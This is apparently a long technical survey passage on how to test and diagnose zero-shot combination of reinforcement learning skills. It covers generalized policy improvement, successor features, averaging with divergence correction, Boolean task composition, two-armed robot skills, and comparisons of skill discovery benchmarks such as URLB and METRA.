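To test zero-shot combination, the tester sets aside task vectors that were not used to train the skills. These should include vectors close to the training tasks, between them, and far from them, as well as vectors with negative weights on things the skills learned to seek. Scaling all the vectors to the same length makes the distances easier to interpret, because doubling every weight moves the vector but doesn't change which policy is best.

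Varying one weight gradually can show where GPI starts to fail. In the two-state example with weights (1, b), GPI is optimal from s0 until b reaches about 0.59, where going to centre becomes worth more than going left. A test with only b = 0.2 and b = 0.5 would have found no loss. The starting state also matters, since with the same weights GPI achieved the best possible return from s1 but not from s0.

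For every task and starting state, the tester compares generalized policy improvement (GPI) with the best single skill, with a policy trained on the task and, in small environments, with the exact optimum. Each gap measures something different.

| Gap in return | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPI minus the best single skill | The benefit of combining skills instead of picking one |
| Trained policy minus GPI | The benefit of training on the task |
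| Optimum minus trained policy | How far the trained policy falls short as a standard |
| GPI with exact values minus GPI with learned values | The loss from errors in the predictions |
| GPI with the true task vector minus GPI with an estimated one | The loss from estimating the task |

The best single skill is the one with the highest return when the tester runs every skill on the new task. With exact values, GPI can't do worse than this skill, so a clearly negative gap means the predictions are wrong. The tester should choose the best skill from one set of runs and score it on another. Otherwise, with twenty skills and noisy returns, the chosen skill's score will be partly luck.

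A large gap between the trained policy and GPI may arise because the skills lack the behaviour the task needs, the predictions are wrong, or GPI missed a path, as it did from s0. If the gap remains with exact values, prediction errors don't explain it. The tester can then evaluate the GPI policy on the new task, add it to the set and run GPI again. If that closes the gap, GPI had missed a path that it could follow once its predictions accounted for its own later choices.

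In a small environment with known dynamics, the tester can compute exact values by solving the recursion directly. In a larger simulator, the tester can estimate them by repeatedly resetting to a state, taking one action and then running an old skill. This is too slow for choosing every action, but a sample of states is enough to check the predictions.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) gives the agent the true task weights during testing, so errors in estimating the task can't affect the result. It measures both the error in predicted action values and how often the agent picks the optimal action. An error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change which action the agent picks, but even a tiny error can if two actions have similar values. The measured error also depends on which values the predictions are compared with. In the two-state example, the prediction of 0.81 is exactly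 right for the old policies but 0.45 below the optimal value.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, the tester can use a normalised score. *SUAF* (2026) divides the improvement over the policy that collected the training data by the largest improvement possible, which it finds by solving for the exact optimum. With the best single skill as the baseline, the score for GPI is

(GPI − best single skill) / (optimum − best single skill)

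In the two-state example, this score is 0 from s0 and 1 from s1. An average of 0.5 would describe neither case, so the tester should also report the scores by starting state. If the best single skill is already close to optimal, the divisor is nearly zero and the score becomes unreliable.

To study the effect of distance, Di Ventura and colleagues fixed the number of training tasks at four, repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, and sorted the results by the distance from the test task to the nearest training task. If the number of training tasks had also varied, the agent would have had more policies in the runs where the nearest task was closer, and the effect of distance would have been hard to separate from the effect of having more policies.

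They also point out that GPI is a borderline case of zero-shot performance, because it has to search through all the stored policies, which takes more computation as their number grows. The tester should therefore report the size of the skill set and any reward samples used to estimate the task vector.

### The founding experiments

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues first tested successor features with GPI in a two-dimensional world of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. There were 12 objects of three types. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and the value of each type changed to a new random number between −1 and 1. The agent faced 250 tasks in a row, keeping the successor features from each one and continuing to learn during the next.

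One baseline, the standard method Q-learning, started each task from scratch. Another, probabilistic policy reuse, sometimes followed an old policy, favouring those that had earned more reward on the current task. Over 30 runs, the agent with successor features and GPI earned on average more than twice as much reward as policy reuse, which itself earned about twice as much as Q-learning. This was true whether the researchers supplied the features or the agent learned them from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks.

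The agent could have done better just because it separated rewards from dynamics, so the researchers also ran it without GPI. Without GPI, it still started ahead of policy reuse, but eventually the two earned reward at the same rate. The version with GPI stayed well ahead of both, so much of the benefit came from combining old policies. In another test, the researchers added 15 worthless objects of six more types and put random noise in the features. Each change lowered the return only gradually.

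This experiment shows that GPI helps an agent learn a series of tasks. It is weaker evidence about zero-shot performance, because the agent continued training for 20,000 steps on every task and the scores cover that whole period.

Their second experiment was closer to a held-out test. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to a target. The agent trained on four of 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers scored it on all 12 during training. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the performance of an untrained agent and 1 was the average result of DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, after training on that target alone. The agent with GPI quickly became nearly optimal on the training targets. It also improved on the eight test targets, although it had no policy trained for them.

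The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the agent learned during training to predict its distance from the test targets too. The test therefore used new goals with features the agent had already trained on. Each task vector had a 1 for its own target and 0 elsewhere, so every test vector was √2 away from every training vector. The bound is therefore the same whether a test target is right beside a training target or on the far side of the arm's reach.

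In 2018, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues ran experiments in a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only through first-person images. Each episode lasted a minute, and the room contained five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons. When the agent picked up an object, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. The agent trained on four base tasks, each with a positive reward for one type of object. The researchers then tested it on nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both.

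One version of the agent kept its policies fixed and learned only the new task vector. For comparison, three baselines trained a new policy on the test task. One kept the image-processing network from the base tasks unchanged, another continued to adjust it, and the third started from scratch.

Across ten runs, the fixed version performed well almost immediately on the new tasks. On some tasks, the baselines caught up or overtook it after many millions of steps. The fixed version also did well on tasks with negative rewards, sometimes much better than the baselines, even though its training had included only positive rewards.

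The baselines did not include the best single old policy, so the returns alone don't show whether GPI was combining policies or just choosing a good one. The researchers checked this by recording which policy determined each action. On tasks with only positive rewards, GPI kept alternating between the old policies, which is good evidence that it was combining them.

Another version of the agent trained a new policy on each test task and added it to the policies GPI could choose from. On tasks with only positive rewards, this version did about as well as the fixed one, and GPI rarely chose the new policy after the early stages. On tasks with negative rewards, GPI came to choose the new policy more often than the old ones, and this version eventually earned more reward than the fixed one. So the old policies were nearly enough for collecting several kinds of object, but training helped the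 agent learn what to avoid.

The researchers also replaced the base tasks with a set that could not represent different values for hats and balloons. On test tasks where those values differed, performance sometimes fell, but usually not by much, so GPI didn't depend on representing the rewards exactly.

Skills can combine poorly even when their features represent the new task's reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues give the example of base tasks that penalise each type of object instead of rewarding it. These tasks can represent the same rewards, since a weight of −1 turns a penalty back into a reward. But standing still is optimal in every task, so the agent could learn four policies that never pick anything up. GPI would then have little useful behaviour to work with on a task that rewards collecting balls. A tester choosing skills to combine therefore has to check how varied their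 behaviour is, as well as which rewards their features can express.

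## When combined policies fail

A combined policy can earn little reward on a new task for several reasons. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) guarantees only that the policy will at least match the best old skill, and only if the predictions are accurate. The features may be unable to express the new reward, or the value estimates may be wrong for actions the old skills rarely took. The skills may also conflict, or the task may need behaviour that none of them contains. The tester needs to find out which cause applies, which the return alone doesn't show, because more data can correct a value estimate but can't supply a missing skill.

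### Rewards that the features cannot express

Successor features give the right values only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the two features are "holding a cup" and "at the sink", each either 0 or 1, and the new task gives a reward of 1 for every step on which both are true. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/3. The fitted reward is then 2/3 for holding a cup at the sink, but also 1/3 for standing there empty-handed. A robot far from any cup may go to the sink, stay there and get no actual reward.

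To detect this, the tester fits the weights on one set of steps and compares the fitted reward with the true reward on a different set. Here the fitted reward is 1/3 too low when both features are present and 1/3 too high when only one is. More data of the same kind won't remove these errors, but a third feature for "holding a cup at the sink" will. The tester should check each kind of step separately, because the average error can be low even when the error is large on the few steps that matter.

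### Changing the weights during a run

Fixed weights fail when a task needs different weights at different moments. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must keep two nutrients within set ranges. Both levels fall at every step, and each type of food contains the nutrients in different proportions. Eating more of a nutrient helps when its level is low and does harm when it is high, so its weight must change sign.

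The option keyboard (2019) handles this because its controller picks new weights after each blend of skills. GPI combines the skills for the chosen weights and can select a special action that ends the blend. Each skill's reward includes a bonus or penalty for stopping. The blend stops when the weighted sum of these bonuses and penalties exceeds the predicted value of continuing.

In the nutrient task, the agent had one skill for each of the two nutrients, and the controller could give each skill a weight of −1, 0 or 1. The researchers compared this agent with one that could only choose between the two skills and one that had no skills. Which of the other two agents did better depended on the target ranges, but the agent that could blend skills did well in both versions of the task. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had skills for walking in three directions, 120 degrees apart,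 and had to reach a moving target. Blending the skills clearly improved its performance, and the robot relied on blends most for directions far from the three it had trained on.

Blending the skills needs no training, but the controller still has to learn each task, so these results are not zero-shot. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, address this by giving the controller the new task vector, w, as an input. At each state it outputs its own weights, z, and the agent acts by

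π(s, w) = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · z(s, w)

If z always equals w, this is ordinary GPI. A different z can correct GPI's mistakes. In the earlier two-state example, weights of −1 send the agent from s0 to s1, and weights of 1 then send it to centre, the path GPI missed.

The controller can only be as good as its base policies allow. A set with an optimal policy for every task vector would be enough, but the size of such a set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre and colleagues build a smaller one:

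1. They train one policy, for example on a task that weights all features equally.
2. They train the controller to use the policies found so far.
3. They pick out the task vectors at which the best available policy changes, and check whether the controller can reproduce the optimal policy for each.
4. If it can't, they train a new policy on one of the tasks it failed, remove any policies that have become redundant, and return to step 2.

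They proved that the finished set lets the controller act optimally on every task whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In their experiments, the method outperformed others based on GPI, and its lead grew with the number of features. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that penalise something unless a feature already counts it as a negative amount. Discovered skills don't come from this procedure, but the check in step 3 would work for any set of skills.

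### Estimates for unfamiliar actions

A skill's successor features are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in its training data. GPI makes this worse because it picks the highest of many predictions, which is often one that is too high. With ten skills and five actions, it compares 50 values. If every true value is 1.0 and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will average about 1.22.

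One test needs only ordinary runs and compares GPI's average return with the highest return predicted at the start. With exact values, the average is at least as high as that prediction. If the measured average is clearly lower, either the value estimates or the fitted reward must be wrong.

To find out which, the tester measures an old skill's value from states that GPI visited, using the simulator resets described earlier. Three numbers matter:

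- the predicted value, ψ · w
- the discounted sum of the fitted reward, φ · w, that the skill actually collected
- the discounted sum of the true reward from the same runs.

A gap between the first two comes from errors in the value estimates, and a gap between the last two comes from errors in the fitted reward. If the value errors are largest for actions that are rare in the training data, the agent needs more data on those actions.

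*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the data can matter. The researchers pooled experience from all the skills so they could also train each skill's estimates on states that only the others visited. For a jumping ball and a jointed arm, this wasn't enough, and they had to train an extra policy, used only to collect data, to visit the area where the solution lay. Their results on these two tasks therefore show how well different rules combine skills when the data covers the solution, and someone testing discovered skills can't assume that it will.

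### Averaging and its correction

A combined policy can fail because of the rule used to combine the skills' values, even when those values are accurate. One alternative to GPI is to average the skills' action values. This works best with maximum-entropy policies, which earn a bonus for varying their actions. These policies pick each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. When a task has several good solutions, the policy uses all of them, so another skill can influence which one the agent chooses.

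Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined two such policies for a task whose reward is the average of the two original rewards:

Q_avg(s, a) = ½ [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)]

This is never lower than the true optimal value, Q*, because it assumes that the agent can earn the best return on both tasks at once. For α = 1, they proved that

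Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

where C adds up the discounted disagreement between the two policies along the path where they disagree most. If the policies always agree, C is zero and averaging is exact.

A simulated arm learned one policy for pushing a cylinder to a given left-right position and another for pushing it to a given near-far position. Averaging the two policies' values made the arm push the cylinder to the point that matched both positions. For three such points, the average error was between 0.09 and 0.15, slightly less than for policies trained directly on each point. The researchers also averaged the values of deterministic policies trained with DDPG. Their bound is infinite for deterministic policies that differ, yet the errors were only 0.09 to 0.19, so an infinite bound doesn't mean that averaging will fail.

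Researchers combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle on a real robot arm. With the obstacle present, the stacking policy hit it every time and stacked the blocks in 3 of 10 runs. The avoidance policy never stacked them, while the combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 runs. These skills were unusually compatible, because the avoidance policy had also been rewarded for moving towards the target block. The researchers collected no new data to combine the policies, but they still had to train a network to choose actions from the averaged values, so the method was not strictly zero-shot.

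Averaging can fail badly when the skills conflict. Suppose a robot stands between two exits, either of which ends the episode. The first skill earns 10 at the left exit and nothing at the right, and the second earns the reverse. The discount is 0.9, and the entropy bonus is too small to matter.

| Action | First skill's value | Second skill's value | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
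| Leave by the right | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait one step | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

Waiting looks best because each skill could still reach its own exit afterwards, but the robot can't leave by both. It waits forever and earns nothing. With GPI, the robot would leave by either exit and earn 5, because GPI evaluates each skill on the new task and so predicts only 4.5 for waiting.

Hunt and colleagues estimate the size of this error and subtract it. For a task that gives the first reward a weight of b and the second a weight of 1 − b, the corrected value is

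Q(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

The correction, C, satisfies

C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)ᵇ π₂(a′|s′)¹⁻ᵇ exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

where the sum is over the next actions, a′, and E averages over the next states, s′. Leave out the last factor for a moment and set b to ½. If both policies choose left and right with the same probabilities, the sum is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no correction. If one goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, the sum is 0.6 and the correction is 0.51αγ. The last factor adds the effect of later disagreements. With an exact C, the result is the optimal value for the new task.

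### Where each rule fails

Hunt and colleagues compared the three rules on tasks that needed different kinds of combination, using a maximum-entropy version of GPI. In a small grid world, they combined left with right, which conflict, and left with up, which are compatible. In their "tricky" tasks, the best behaviour is a compromise. Each skill earned 1 per step in a place where the other earned nothing, and both earned 0.75 in a third place. With equal weights, the shared place is worth 0.75 per step and each separate place only 0.5, but each skill on its own earns more in its separate place.

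| Task | GPI | Averaging | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, left and right | Good | Poor | Good |
| Grid, left and up | Fell short | Good | Good |
| Grid, compromise | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Point mass, compromise | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Jointed arm, compromise | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Jumping ball, compromise | Mostly good | Poor | Mostly good |
| Four-legged ant, compromise | Good | Poor | Good |
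| Four-legged ant, conflicting goals | Good | Poor | Good |

GPI did well on the conflicting tasks because following one old skill was nearly the best the agent could do. On the task that combined left and up, the agent didn't consistently pursue both rewards at once.

The discount factor may explain why GPI found the compromise with the ball and the ant but not with the point mass or the arm. An old skill already at the shared place will leave for its own reward if that reward is close enough. Ignoring the entropy bonus, this means within 28 steps for the point mass and the arm (discount factor 0.99), 5 steps for the ant (0.95) and 2 steps for the ball (0.9). An old skill was therefore more likely to stay at the shared place in the ball and ant tasks, and GPI's predictions would have included the reward for staying.

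Divergence correction didn't clearly fail on any of these tasks. A simplified version, which learned C only for b = ½ and scaled it for other weights, did worse on the point mass, but using GPI's value as a minimum fixed this. The full correction has to learn C for every pair of skills, so twenty skills need 190 corrections, and Hunt and colleagues expect learning to be harder for blends of more than two skills. Its weights also can't be negative, so it can't make the agent avoid something that a skill seeks. GPI doesn't need to learn corrections for each pair, and it allows negative weights.

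Barreto and colleagues also compared GPI with averaging on the moving-target task. GPI did better, even with maximum-entropy skills whose settings they had chosen to suit averaging.

### When the needed behaviour is missing

Neither skill goes to the shared place that the compromise tasks require, but divergence correction produced that behaviour from the same skills. The failures of GPI and averaging therefore didn't show that the skill set was inadequate.

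A better test starts with a policy trained on the new task. At each state along its successful runs, the tester tries many task vectors and checks whether any leads GPI to take a similar action. If every state has a vector that works, a controller like the option keyboard's could follow the whole path. If any state has none, that controller can't follow this path, and the set probably needs another skill. For example, if opening the gripper never benefits any of the skills, there may be no task vector that leads GPI to open it. The tester should check that other successful paths are blocked too, since the trained policy may have found only one of several.

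### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

A weighted sum can't express "and", as the example of the cup and the sink showed. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, define logical operations for tasks in which the agent has to finish in one of several goal states. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two tasks, then

- "1 or 2" has reward max(r₁, r₂)
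- "1 and 2" has reward min(r₁, r₂)
- "not 1" has reward r_max + r_min − r₁

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the family gives for that state and action.

The agent can apply the same operations to its action values, but ordinary values don't contain enough information because, as *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) also explains, they describe only the return from the nearest goal. Suppose one task accepts the top two rooms in a four-room house, and another accepts the left two. The top-left room satisfies both, but an agent near the top-right room has learned only the value of going there for the first task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use extended values, Q(s, g, a), which give the value of finishing at each possible goal g, with a large penalty for finishing anywhere else. After combining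 these values, the agent takes the action with the highest value for any single goal. Each room has a different pair of labels showing whether each task accepts it, so logical expressions can pick out any of the 16 possible sets of rooms.

Averaging the two rewards would sometimes send the agent to the wrong room. Suppose each task gives 2 for a room it accepts and 0 for any other, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent is 2 steps from the top-right room, which only one task accepts, and 15 steps from the top-left room, which both accept. With the average, the top-right room is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the top-left room is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent goes to the top-right room. With the minimum, the top-right room is worth only 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the agent goes to the top-left room.

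The logical operations are exact if all the tasks share the same deterministic environment and their rewards differ only in the final states. The usual laws of logic hold only if every final state also has one of only two possible rewards. If rewards can range from 0 to 2 and a room is worth 0.5, "not" makes the room worth 1.5, and "this task or not this task" also makes it worth 1.5 instead of 2.

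If the environment is random, the combined values can be wrong. Suppose a robot heads for room A over an icy floor but may slide towards room B. The value of "A or B" should include the chance to switch to B after a slide, but the larger of the two separate values assumes that the robot sticks to one room. The robot can still switch, because it compares the goals again at every step. This may partly explain why Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that policies stayed optimal or very close to it in tests that broke the assumptions, with random movement, rewards along the way and tasks with different final states.

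Some requirements don't fit the algebra. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra is designed for finding the shortest path to a goal. "Reach the kitchen and stay off the wet floor" depends on the route as well as the final state. "Fetch a cup and then a plate" involves two goals in turn, while "and" in the algebra means one final state that satisfies both tasks. Many discovered skills also have no goal state, so the agent would have to learn extended values before it could use these operations.

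### Skills for different parts of a body

A robot may also need to run one skill with its left arm and another with its right. If the skills are independent, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the separate probabilities:

π(a_L, a_R | x) = π_L(a_L | x) × π_R(a_R | x)

*SkillVLA* (Zhai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language-action models could combine skills learned separately by each arm of a real two-armed robot. The training data had three skills for each arm. One arm's skills involved a cup, a box and a mug, and the other's were placing a cake, stirring and smashing. In every demonstration, one arm acted while the other stayed still. The test covered all nine pairings of the two arms' skills, none of which had appeared in training.

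The "expected" column shows what each model would have scored if every skill had kept its single-arm success rate and failures had been independent.

| Model | Skills one at a time | New pairings, expected | New pairings, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77% | 58% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 70% | 48% | 0% |
| TwinVLA | 67% | 44% | 4% |
| SkillVLA | 78% | 61% | 51% |

π0.5 and SkillVLA were almost equal on single skills, so those scores gave no warning of the difference. Unreliable skills can't explain the zero either, since π0.5 should have succeeded in more than half of the runs. When asked to use both arms, π0.5 and π0-FAST often moved one and left the other idle, as in the demonstrations. They had apparently learned "move this arm and keep the other still" as a single behaviour. The single-arm tests always kept the other arm still, so they couldn't reveal this.

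SkillVLA generates a separate instruction for each arm and carries out each instruction with a separate network. The two networks exchange information only when the model predicts that the arms need to cooperate. TwinVLA also processes the arms separately but always shares information between them, which suggests that separate networks alone are not enough. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part of SkillVLA's design contributed.

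Completely separating the arms hurts performance on tasks that require cooperation. On three such tasks, including lifting a ball, SkillVLA succeeded 48% of the time, but only 17% when the researchers cut the link between the arms. A skill set for a whole body therefore needs two tests, one with new pairings of independent skills and one with tasks that require coordination.

These models learned from demonstrations, but a discovered skill could have the same fault. If a robot learned to wave only while standing still, its waving skill may also hold the legs in place. To check, the tester can run each arm skill with each of the other leg skills and compare how often both succeed with the product of their separate success rates. A lower combined rate doesn't prove that the robot learned the two movements as one, because waving may also upset its balance.

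### How to read a failure

The tester should check the fitted reward and the value estimates first, because switching to another combining rule proves little if the values are wrong.

| Result | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The fitted reward is wrong on new steps, and more data doesn't help | Features |
| Old skills collect less of the fitted reward than their successor features predict | Value estimates |
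| The same skills succeed with another rule, or with weights that change during the run | Combining rule |
| At some point on every known successful path, no task vector produces the needed action | Skill set |
| Skills for different body parts work separately but rarely together, and the robot repeats its training pattern | Skill set (the skills are not separate) |

A shortfall can have different causes under different combination rules. If GPI earns less than predicted, the values or the fitted reward contain an error. Averaging can earn less than predicted even when both are exact, because its prediction assumes that the skills don't conflict. The tester can check for conflict by comparing the skills' preferred actions in the states the combined policy visits.

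A failure may also have more than one cause. Suppose GPI earns 2 on a new task and a policy trained on the task earns 10. If replacing the predictions with measured values raises GPI's return to 5, wrong estimates account for 3 points of the 8-point gap. If a controller that changes the weights then reaches 9 with the same skills, the combining rule accounts for another 4. A new skill could add at most 1 more, unless the trained policy falls short of the optimum.

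## Comparing skill sets found without a designer

To compare skill discovery methods, researchers usually give an agent each set of skills and report how well it performs a task. But a high-level controller has to choose among the skills, so the score depends on both the skills and the controller. For example, if one agent reaches a goal in 70% of runs with skill set A and a learned controller, and another reaches it in 80% with set B and a planner, the difference could come entirely from the planner.

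Using the same controller for both sets is fairer but may still favour one of them. A planner relies on predictions of where each skill will end, so it works best with skills that end consistently. A learned controller can work with erratic skills if it chooses a new skill often enough to correct for them. One set might therefore do better with a planner and the other with a learned controller.

### Separating the skills from the controller

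To separate the effect of the skills from that of the controller, the tester freezes every skill set, so that training on the task can't change the skills, and pairs each set with several controllers. The tester should train each learned controller from scratch for each set, because a controller trained with one set may choose skills badly from another.

A search through skill sequences in the simulator is useful as an extra controller. If the search finds a sequence that performs the task but the learned controller fails, the limit is the controller. If a thorough search finds no such sequence, the limit is probably the skills. The tester should rerun any successful sequence, because the best of many thousands may have succeeded by luck.

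Every skill set should get the same number of discovery steps, and every controller the same number of training steps. The size of the set also matters. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods which try to cover all states can produce too many skills for a controller to handle. Some methods learn a short list of skills, while others learn a continuous range, such as one skill for every direction. The tester can draw 16 directions from the range to match a list of 16 skills. This might handicap a method that benefits from the directions in between, so it makes sense to report the result with the full range as well.

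Three reference sets help to interpret the scores.

| Reference set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random skills, such as networks with random weights, run for the same number of steps | The benefit of committing to any behaviour for several steps |
| Primitive actions | How well the controller does without skills |
| Hand-made skills | Whether the controller can do the task when it has suitable skills |

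If the agent fails even with the hand-made skills, the task is too hard for that controller, and low scores for the discovered sets are no evidence against them.

Which skill set performs best can also depend on the tasks used to compare them. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2021) studies the trade-off between general skills, which allow fine control, and specific ones, which speed up the controller's learning. The right balance depends on the task. This was easy to miss because earlier work had mostly used navigation tasks, which naturally suit skills for moving around. The paper introduces a set of sparse-reward tasks for two-legged robots and a three-layer controller that adjusts the balance for each task.

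### What the Unsupervised RL Benchmark measures

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, on which many discovery methods report scores. An agent first explores for 2 million steps with no task reward. It then trains on one task for 100,000 steps, starting from the network weights it learned while exploring. Its score is its return on that task divided by the return of an agent that trained on the task for 2 million steps. There are 12 tasks, four for each of three simulated robots:

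- a two-legged walker stands, walks, runs or flips
- a four-legged robot stands, walks, runs or jumps
- a robot arm reaches for one of four positions.

None of these tasks requires the agent to finish one skill and start another. The second phase also changes the skills, so a high score may mean only that exploration produced a good starting policy. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed the benchmark's standard practice for their main results and picked skills at random for fine-tuning, so no controller had to learn which skill to use when.

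The best methods Laskin and colleagues tested scored between 40% and 70%. When the agents observed state variables rather than images, an agent that started from random weights did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. DIAYN and the other two skill-based methods did worse as a group than methods that explore without learning separate skills. In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer left the final score no better or made it worse. These results are weak evidence on whether the skills compose. Laskin and colleagues suggest that skill-based methods may need a different way of adapting to a task.

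Part of a good score can come from a world model, a network that learns to predict the consequences of actions, rather than from a policy. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) combined several exploration methods with a world model and found this effective for pre-training. Xiao and colleagues also used a world model in their image tests. An agent that keeps its world model for the second phase may learn quickly even if its skills are useless.

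Xiao and colleagues ran 13 algorithms on the 12 tasks with ten random seeds each. The table shows average scores after leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the runs.

| Method | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| SD3, their own method | 77.4% |
| BeCL | 75.4% |
| CIC | 75.2% |
| APT, which explores without learning skills | 67.7% |
| METRA | 61.0% |
| CSD | 54.9% |
| APS | 43.6% |

DIAYN's results show how much the starting policy matters. Compared with the same learning algorithm without pre-training, pre-training with DIAYN roughly doubled the return on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. It lowered the return on all four walker tasks and reduced it to less than a third on the arm tasks. The discovery objective was the same for all three robots, but it produced a good starting policy only for the four-legged one.

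### Sequencing discovered skills

DIAYN rewards a skill for being easy to recognise, and a small difference in posture can be enough for that. METRA rewards distance instead. *METRA* (2023) describes it as covering a compact space of skills in which distance reflects the time needed to get from one state to another. The agent learns a function φ that maps each state to a point in this space, with consecutive states meant to be no more than 1 apart. A skill z is a direction, and its reward for a step from s to s′ is

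(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate terms cancel, and the undiscounted total reward is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. The skill gets the most reward by moving φ(s) as far as possible along z, wherever it starts. This should help with composition, because the objective still applies after another skill has moved the robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can make progress on it from an awkward pose.

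Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, showed that METRA is closer to the older diversity methods than it appears. When they trained it on a simulated ant for 20 million steps, the limit of 1 held only on average, with a mean squared distance of 0.988 between consecutive states but variation in individual distances. They also proved that METRA's objective for learning φ approximates a contrastive one, which raises (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z for the skill that produced the step and lowers it for skills drawn at random. Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), optimises the contrastive objective directly. Like METRA, it rewards skills using only the term for the skill that produced the step. When they added the term for random skills to the reward, CSF failed to discover skills.

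CSF also learns the successor features of φ(s′) − φ(s) for each skill, but uses them to train the skills, not to combine old policies through GPI.

Zheng and colleagues compared CSF and METRA with DIAYN, DADS, CIC and VISR, using ten random seeds. To test sequencing, they trained a controller that picked a new skill at fixed intervals. In one task a humanoid had to reach a given place, and in the other HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to jump over hurdles. CSF and METRA did best, with similar results.

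This tests handoffs in a way that the fine-tuning benchmark does not. In CSF's training, each run used a single skill, whereas the controller switched skills partway through a run. However, both tasks involved moving the body rather than handling objects, and Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how well CSF would scale to environments with more objects or more randomness.

The comparison may also be unfair to DADS, which its designers built for use with a planner. DADS rewards a step when the next state is easy to predict from the current state and the skill but hard to predict from the state alone:

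log q(s′|s, z) − log p(s′|s)

The predictor q that supplies this reward can also simulate skills, so a planner can try out sequences before the robot moves. A learned controller doesn't use the predictor. METRA's skills may have suited the learned controller better than DADS's did, but still do worse than DADS's skills with a planner. Running both skill sets with both the planner and the learned controller would show whether this is so.

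The methods also ranked differently with a learned controller than with fine-tuning. CIC scored 14 points higher than METRA in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark results after fine-tuning, but METRA did better in the sequencing tests. The tasks, robots and amounts of training also differed, so how the skills were used may not be the only reason for the change in ranking. Even so, a benchmark score after fine-tuning is a poor basis for choosing skills to sequence.

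### Combining skills without training

VISR and APS were early attempts to combine skill discovery with successor features. VISR learns its features with a discriminator, much as DIAYN does, and uses the same vector to identify a skill and to describe a task. Given a new reward, the agent estimates the task vector and runs the matching skill. APS adds a reward for visiting many different states. It scored 43.6% in the table above after 100,000 steps of further training, so that result isn't zero-shot.

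Zheng and colleagues tested zero-shot goal reaching by measuring the share of time steps that the agent spent at the goal. To choose a skill for a goal g, CSF and METRA use the direction from the current state:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

An agent that recalculates which skill to use as it moves will change skills on the way. All the methods, including VISR, did about equally well on HalfCheetah. On the humanoid, METRA did best and CSF was a close second.

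Forward-backward representations don't need a set of features chosen in advance. They approximate the successor measure, which is the expected discounted time that a policy will spend in each future state. One network, F, describes the current state, the action and the policy, and another, B, describes the future state. Their dot product, weighted by how common the future state is in the data, approximates the time spent there. For a new reward r, the agent calculates

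z = E[r(s) B(s)]

from a sample of states with known rewards, and then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. The cost of this calculation doesn't grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned, so it avoids the search that makes GPI a borderline zero-shot method.

Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning from zero-shot methods because a planner can produce behaviour that the agent hadn't learned. By that definition, DADS with a planner is not zero-shot, even though it needs no further training. A tester should therefore report both whether the agent trained on the task and how it chose its skills.

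Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that forward-backward representations overvalue actions missing from the data. In one example, they removed every leftward action from a maze dataset, which still left enough information to reach two goals. The standard method reached neither goal, while a version that lowers the value of missing actions for all task vectors reached both. The same error can affect GPI, as the last section described, but forward-backward representations use one set of networks to supply the values for every task, so a gap in the data can harm performance on all tasks.

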